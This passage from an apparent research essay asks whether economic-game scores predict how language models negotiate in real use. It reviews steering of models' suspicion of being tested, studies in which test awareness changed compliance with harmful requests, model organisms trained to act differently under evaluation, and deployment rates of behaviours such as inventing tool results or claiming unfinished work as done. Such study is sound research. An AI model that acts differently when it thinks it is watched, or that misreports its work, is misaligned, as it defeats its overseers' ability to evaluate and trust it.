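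The features in the middle rows are directions that a separate program had found in the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering with relevant features can partly recover hidden abilities. But the questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. Steering that only disrupted the model's attempt to pick wrong answers would recover about 22 per cent of the lost accuracy. The emoticon feature recovered that much, and the best feature did hardly better. Applying the same steering to a model that was trying to answer correctly would help show whether the steering only causes disruption, because disruption should lower that model's accuracy from 58.6 per cent.

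Disruption would be especially misleading in a dictator game. A model that picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random would give $50 on average, so a broken model could look fair. Checking the individual answers would reveal the problem, as would asking the model how much each player receives.

A third check is to steer the model both towards and away from suspicion. If adding suspicion raises giving, removing it should lower giving, unless there was little suspicion to remove. If giving changes in the same direction both times, that suggests that steering damaged the model or that suspicion and behaviour are related in a more complicated way.

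### What happened when researchers steered suspicion

The clearest evidence that models differ comes from *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), also known as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that mentioned either a plausible website or an obviously invented one. An AI judge marked passages in three reasoning models' output that expressed suspicion of a test, and the researchers trained a probe to distinguish these from passages that didn't. They then edited the model's weights rather than changing its activations during a run. They found the 800 rows of weights that best matched the probe's direction and added or subtracted that direction.

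The edits greatly changed how often the models' reasoning mentioned a test. They didn't clearly change compliance with the original requests, so Abdelnabi and Salem tried 150 simpler tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each cell shows the result with suspicion of a test reduced, unchanged and increased.

| Model | Reasoning shows suspicion | Harmful tasks carried out, real names |
|---|---|---|
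| QwQ-32B | 0.8%, 17.7%, 57.9% | 28.8%, 36.2%, 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2%, 22.9%, 44.7% | 41.8%, 20.1%, 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 0.9%, 11.7%, 27.9% | 9.4%, 12.0%, 27.5% |

Increasing suspicion made QwQ and the DeepSeek model more willing to do harm, while reducing it made Qwen3 more willing. With 150 tasks, only the changes of 15 points or more are clearly too large to be chance.

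Even these results are hard to attribute to suspicion alone. Qwen3 had carried out the request 46.1 per cent of the time when its reasoning showed no suspicion, and 14.5 per cent of the time when it showed suspicion. The direction may therefore partly separate compliance from refusal, and subtracting it could have weakened refusals directly. This can't explain the result for QwQ, which had a similar gap but complied more when the edit added suspicion. Abdelnabi and Salem's main results include no random edits of equal size and no test of general ability, so the edits could also have changed behaviour by damaging the models.

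Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once and measured its compliance with 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "test" raised compliance by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by 7.5. Random directions of matched size had no such effect. Steering a single layer in three other models barely changed how well they told tests from real use, so finding no effect at one layer is weak evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested doesn't affect what it does.

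The same study got the opposite result when it changed the prompt. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered harmful compliance by an average of 4.8 points across 35 models. The results may differ because Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to that average, or because the sentence about a grader encourages good behaviour while the steering direction suggests that nothing in the situation is real. Adding a test cue to a dictator game and steering suspicion could likewise produce opposite results, even if both experiments were done correctly.

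Steering can also make a model talk about tests without changing what it does. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the test side, the average awareness score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B, on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way could barely lower the scores, since the averages without steering were already below 0.07. Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some settings. The researchers didn't measure whether the models' decisions changed, and they report random controls for their probes but not for the steering. A model may write more about evaluators simply because steering put the topic into its activations.

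### Models with a known answer

In all these experiments, nobody knows how the model would behave if it never suspected a test. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately added trait. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier model organism, from Hua and colleagues, that writes type hints in tests but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds.) The model had also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering it towards treating its situation as deployment made the type hints less common, which is the expected result if steering works.

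The newer model organism is closer to what a study of games would need, because its telltale behaviour isn't limited to code, it has learned not to mention tests in its reasoning, and it uses ordinary cues in the prompt to infer that it is being tested. A researcher could train a similar model to give $50 when it thinks it is being tested and $20 otherwise, then check whether steering lowers the $50 to $20. Success would show that steering can work on a deliberately trained habit, though a habit that arose by accident during ordinary training might be less clear-cut.

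### What does the direction represent?

A direction built from one pair of phrases may depend mostly on those phrases. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting deployment, keeping the task text identical. This gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models.

Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.9995 for directions built from the same wording but different tasks, and only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, for directions built from different wordings. Two researchers who both say they are removing suspicion could therefore be making quite different changes to the model.

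The wording also affects comparisons between models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, one choice of wording gave a correlation of 0.94 between model size and how well the probe detected tests, while another gave −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Four models is a small sample. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, the size of the effects varied, but wording could still reverse the trend.

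Many studies score their probes on the same 400 questions, but Noël found that counting words is enough to separate the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Like Devbunova's result on exam formats, this finding criticizes the measurement. Noël does not claim that models lack information about whether they are being tested, and did no steering.

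Averaging directions from several wordings should help. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.37, a single direction has a cosine of about 0.61 with the part they all share, and the average of nine has a cosine of about 0.92. This assumes new wordings would differ from one another as much as Noël's do. The shared part could still be something other than suspicion, such as formality.

Even a direction that tracks suspicion may combine different kinds of suspicion. Abdelnabi and Salem trained their probe only on passages about being tested, but adding its direction to QwQ also raised the share of responses that treated the situation as hypothetical, from 32 to 71 per cent. Believing that it is being tested and believing that the situation is hypothetical could have opposite effects on how much a model gives in a dictator game, so steering both at once could produce no change on average.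 A study of games should therefore build separate directions, for example one from prompts that announce a fairness test and another from prompts that announce a strategy puzzle.

A more practical limit is that steering requires access to a model's activations or weights, and outsiders usually receive only a closed model's text. Developers can steer their own models, as Anthropic did when it made Claude mention tests less, but a company choosing between closed models can't steer them during a dictator game. It has to rely on the developer, on changes to the prompt, or on results from open models that may be worse at detecting tests.

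### An experiment for economic games

Researchers have already steered other behaviour in economic games. Cook and colleagues changed how equally models divided money, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) changed models' strategies using directions for character traits. *MetaSteer* (2026) steered models in the dictator and ultimatum games, with 200 runs for each condition. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, a generosity direction from the dictator game also worked in the ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with the direction added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted.

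This suggests that the games have something in common inside the model. A researcher could test whether real work shares it by adding the same direction while the model handles a purchase over twenty emails. If the model's concessions didn't change, the game score would seem more likely to reflect a habit specific to games. If they did change, that would show the direction can affect real work, although it might have little effect there without steering.

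An experiment on suspicion would derive a steering direction for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, using several wordings that mention neither money nor fairness. The model would then play the canonical and disguised games with no steering, with the suspicion direction added, with it removed, and with at least 19 random directions. Separate steered copies would be asked whether the prompt was a test, to check whether steering had changed suspicion. Others would be asked to work out the payoffs, to check that the model still understood the game.

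The invented model from the market-stall example gives $55 when it suspects a test and $25 when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 70 per cent of canonical games and 10 per cent of disguised ones. If suspicion is the only cause of the difference, perfect steering would have these effects:

| | Canonical game | Disguised game |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | $46 | $28 |
| Suspicion removed | $25 | $25 |
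| Suspicion added in every run | $55 | $55 |

Removing suspicion lowers giving by $21 in the canonical game but only $3 in the disguised one, while adding it changes giving more in the disguised game. This pattern is much better evidence that suspicion affects giving than a change in one game would be, because a direction that affected generosity would probably change both games by similar amounts.

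| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Suspicion changes but giving stays at $46 and $28 | Recall, a habit or the story causes the difference |
| Giving changes by about $10 in both games | The direction affects generosity directly |
| Giving rises when suspicion is removed | The model mostly took the game for a strategy puzzle |
| Giving moves towards $50 whichever way the researcher steers, and answers become scattered | Steering has damaged the model |
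| Random directions change giving just as much | The effect has nothing to do with suspicion |

Even the clearest result would explain only why the two games differ. To test whether steering improves prediction, a researcher would need many open models and an embedded game for each. The steered scores would predict better than the ordinary ones if they ranked the models in an order closer to the ranking from the embedded game, played without steering.

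### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Training is an intervention, and some developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage. A researcher can give every checkpoint the same canonical, disguised and embedded games and see which scores change together. The table shows invented results before and after one stage of training.

| | Canonical | Disguised | Embedded |
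|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50 | $42 | $40 |
| After, if training changed a general disposition | $30 | $22 | $20 |
| After, if it changed a habit in any short question about sharing | $30 | $22 | $40 |
| After, if it changed a response to the canonical form only | $30 | $42 | $40 |

The second row is the only case in which the fall in the canonical score would have correctly predicted the fall in the longer task. A researcher who ran only the canonical game would see the same $20 drop in all three cases.

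The seven model families that Liu and colleagues tested would be a good place to start. Base models may be unable to complete twenty emails, so the full comparison might have to begin after instruction tuning. Each family would then provide one data point, the change from the instruction-tuned version to the later one, and a correlation across seven data points must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Copies of a model saved during a stage of training would provide more data, but neighbouring copies are too similar to count as independent.

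Suspicion can also change between checkpoints. In the two Olmo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues found that the direction for being in a test existed in the base version, changed during instruction tuning, and then stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later stages. A researcher could probably use one direction for all the later checkpoints but would need a separate one for the base model.

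Steering of the same strength may not have the same effect at each training stage. Heidari and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect grows with every stage, but it did so only in the 7B model. In the 32B model, it was largest in the base version, shrank after instruction tuning and grew again after reasoning training. A researcher should therefore adjust the strength until each checkpoint shows the same measured suspicion, then compare the canonical scores again. If a $20 fall in the canonical score between checkpoints disappears, a change in suspicion probably caused it. If the fall remains while the embedded score stays at $40, training has more likely changed a habit tied to the game.

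## How could a prediction be checked against records of real use?

A researcher could publish predictions based on game scores, then compare them with what the same models did in real negotiations and purchases. Nobody appears to have done this for economic games. OpenAI has tried something similar for other kinds of behaviour, using real ChatGPT conversations. Its forecasts were often close but sometimes badly wrong.

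### Fixing the predictions and the outcomes

The researcher would give every model the same games, in several wordings and in the role it has in deployment. Before looking at any deployment records, the researcher would register the scores and predictions in a public archive. A rank prediction might be that models giving more in the games also concede more to suppliers. A level prediction might be that one model concedes $10 to $20 of every $100 at stake. Registration rules out the after-the-fact explanations that Navarro-Martinez and Pirla warn about in studies of people.

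The researcher also has to define the deployed behaviour in advance.

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Concessions | Share of the gap between the two sides' latest offers that the model gives up in its next offer |
| Division of the surplus | Share of the total gain from the deal that goes to the other party |
| Disclosure of known defects | Share of sales in which a model that knows of a defect mentions it before the buyer agrees |
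| Treatment of the other party | Rate of false claims, threats and silence about the other side's mistakes |

If a buyer's agent offers $70, the seller asks for $90 and the agent then offers $78, the agent has conceded $8 of the $20 gap, or 40 per cent. Anyone with the transcript can calculate that. Calculating how the two sides split the surplus also requires both sides' price limits, and one company's records will usually lack the other side's limit.

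The people who score the transcripts should not see the models' names or game scores. If AI judges do most of the scoring, people should check a sample of the scores, because Contreras found that AI judges made a questionnaire look more valid than human raters did.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting a model's misbehaviour and checking the forecasts against real use. The researchers took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind was the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the same rates in the newer model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3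 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

None of the 20 behaviours was economic, though several concerned honesty. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
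| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across the three newer models, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the changes that were at least 1.5-fold, and their correlation with the actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are common and others rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption, but overall it did not. A forecast based on games should also have to beat the assumption that a new model will behave like its predecessor.

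They also checked how well an ordinary test predicts deployment, which is closer to the question about games. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test uses messages that provoked bad replies from earlier models. Among 13 large changes in disallowed content, such as hate or help with crimes, the test correctly predicted the direction of seven, and the replays correctly predicted twelve. They converted test results into expected deployment rates by fitting a line to the logarithms of three earlier models' test and deployment rates. For help with non-violent crimes, this method predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. Thirteen changes are too few for a precise comparison. Still, the test messages came from real users and resemble real use much more than a dictator game does.

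The study also shows why registration is useful. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. About six weeks later they registered a revised set, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found errors in the two rival forecasts. Correcting these errors made the rivals look better and raised the p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. They no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

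### How often models took real conversations for tests

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of the real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a figure of 5.1 per cent for replayed conversations. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

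This rate is far below the one-half that Li and colleagues found for coding sessions, so the false-alarm rate probably depends on the kind of work and the judge. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison between tests and deployment.

### What usage analyses measure

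Anthropic studies real conversations with a tool first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researcher sees only categories and percentages. *Clio* (2024) describes two sampling methods. One selects replies at random, which favours long conversations, and the other selects whole conversations with equal probability. The choice can affect the results of a bargaining study, because a negotiation of forty messages may end differently from one of four, so researchers would have to make it in advance.

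Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the analysis closest to bargaining. It measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in about 38,000 conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations in which users pushed back, and in 9 per cent of the others. A one-shot dictator game contains no pushback, so it could miss a tendency to give way under pressure.

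Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared three models in 309,815 conversations from 2026, controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The models differed most on a scale from deference to caution. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.6 was 0.09, while Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. These figures imply that the choice of model accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between conversations on that scale. A game score could therefore rank models correctly by their average behaviour and still be almost useless for predicting any one conversation. The Decoder points out that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models compared, also assigned the value labels.

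### How much could 25 models show?

Suppose that a study of 25 models finds a correlation of 0.4 between game scores and concessions in deployment. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. Here z is 0.424 and the standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.006 to 0.842. Converted back, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.69. The games could be almost useless for ranking models, or quite good at it.

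Even this interval is too narrow, because models from one developer share training data and methods. If 25 models from five developers provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.82. Raising the lower limit to 0.2 would take about 82 independent models.

Scoring more deals per model reduces the random error that weakens the observed correlation, as the reliability formula predicts. If this raised the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6, the confidence interval for 25 independent models would become 0.27 to 0.80. But n would still be 25, even with 1,000 deals per model, because deals by the same model are not independent tests of the prediction. A researcher who entered 25,000 as n would get an interval of 0.39 to 0.41 for a correlation of 0.4, which is far too narrow.

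Researchers can also use repeated measurements to study a single model, for example to test whether it concedes more when its client's instructions are vague. To learn whether generous models in general concede more, they need to compare different models.

### Why ordinary records are hard to compare

Companies give their models different instructions and tools. If companies that want tough negotiators tend to choose Model A, its records will show tough bargaining even if the model itself is accommodating. Replaying the same conversations with every model removes this problem, because each model gets the same instructions and the same counterpart.

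But a replay tests only the model's next reply. If the new model offers $75 where the old one offered $80, the seller's recorded answer no longer fits, and we can't know what the final price would have been. A replay that starts halfway through a negotiation also includes the old model's earlier offers. Anthropic notes that Claude tries to stay consistent with the conversation so far, so such a replay may understate the differences between models.

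Another AI model could play the seller. For coding work, Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools and gave it the original session, the code and examples of earlier tool responses. A judge then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without this material. A simulated seller could be just as convincing but agree to a different price than a real seller would, so its concessions would need to be checked against those of real sellers.

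Models also don't stay in use for long. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.1 covers only four weeks, and the sample for GPT-5.2 starts two days later. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. A level prediction should therefore name the period it covers, which for GPT-5.4 was 7 to 21 days after release.

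The most relevant records are also the hardest to get. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT left out business accounts and the API, which companies use to build their own products. This is where one would expect to find purchasing agents. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams saw only aggregate results, and Anthropic again excluded business and API customers. Privacy filters can also hide rare activities. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks from tools such as Anthropic's Clio, explains that Clio removes categories with few conversations, for example fewer than 50.

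### What outsiders can do

An outside researcher can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. It ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 behaviours, once by their replies to WildChat and once by their real ChatGPT conversations. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57. This is encouraging for predicting how models rank, although all five came from one developer. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so WildChat probably contains few long negotiations.

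A field experiment with consenting participants would be better suited to bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers a template, in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Participants learned only at the end which market's deals they would carry out. That market had only Opus agents, so the comparison between the models comes from deals that nobody carried out.

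For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Prices also depended on the other party, with Opus sellers averaging $24.18 when the buyer was Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer was also Opus. Random assignment keeps such differences from skewing comparisons between models, because every model faces a similar mix of goods, clients and counterparts.

In Affonso's games, the larger Claude models cooperated much more than the Haiku models. Someone who predicted from this that Opus would be the softer negotiator would have been wrong here. But one pair of models is too few to test a ranking, and Opus may simply be more skilled.

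Testing whether the games predict behavior in deployment would require many more models, from several developers. If 25 models each took part in 100 deals, with two models per deal, there would be 1,250 deals. Anthropic's real market produced 186, so about seven markets of that size would be enough. At that market's average price of about $20, the goods would sell for about $25,000 in total.

The researcher would first register the game scores, then privately ask participants for their price limits to calculate how each deal divided the surplus. Some sellers could also tell their agents about a real defect, such as a worn bicycle chain, without saying whether to mention it. The researcher could then check the transcript to see whether the agent did.
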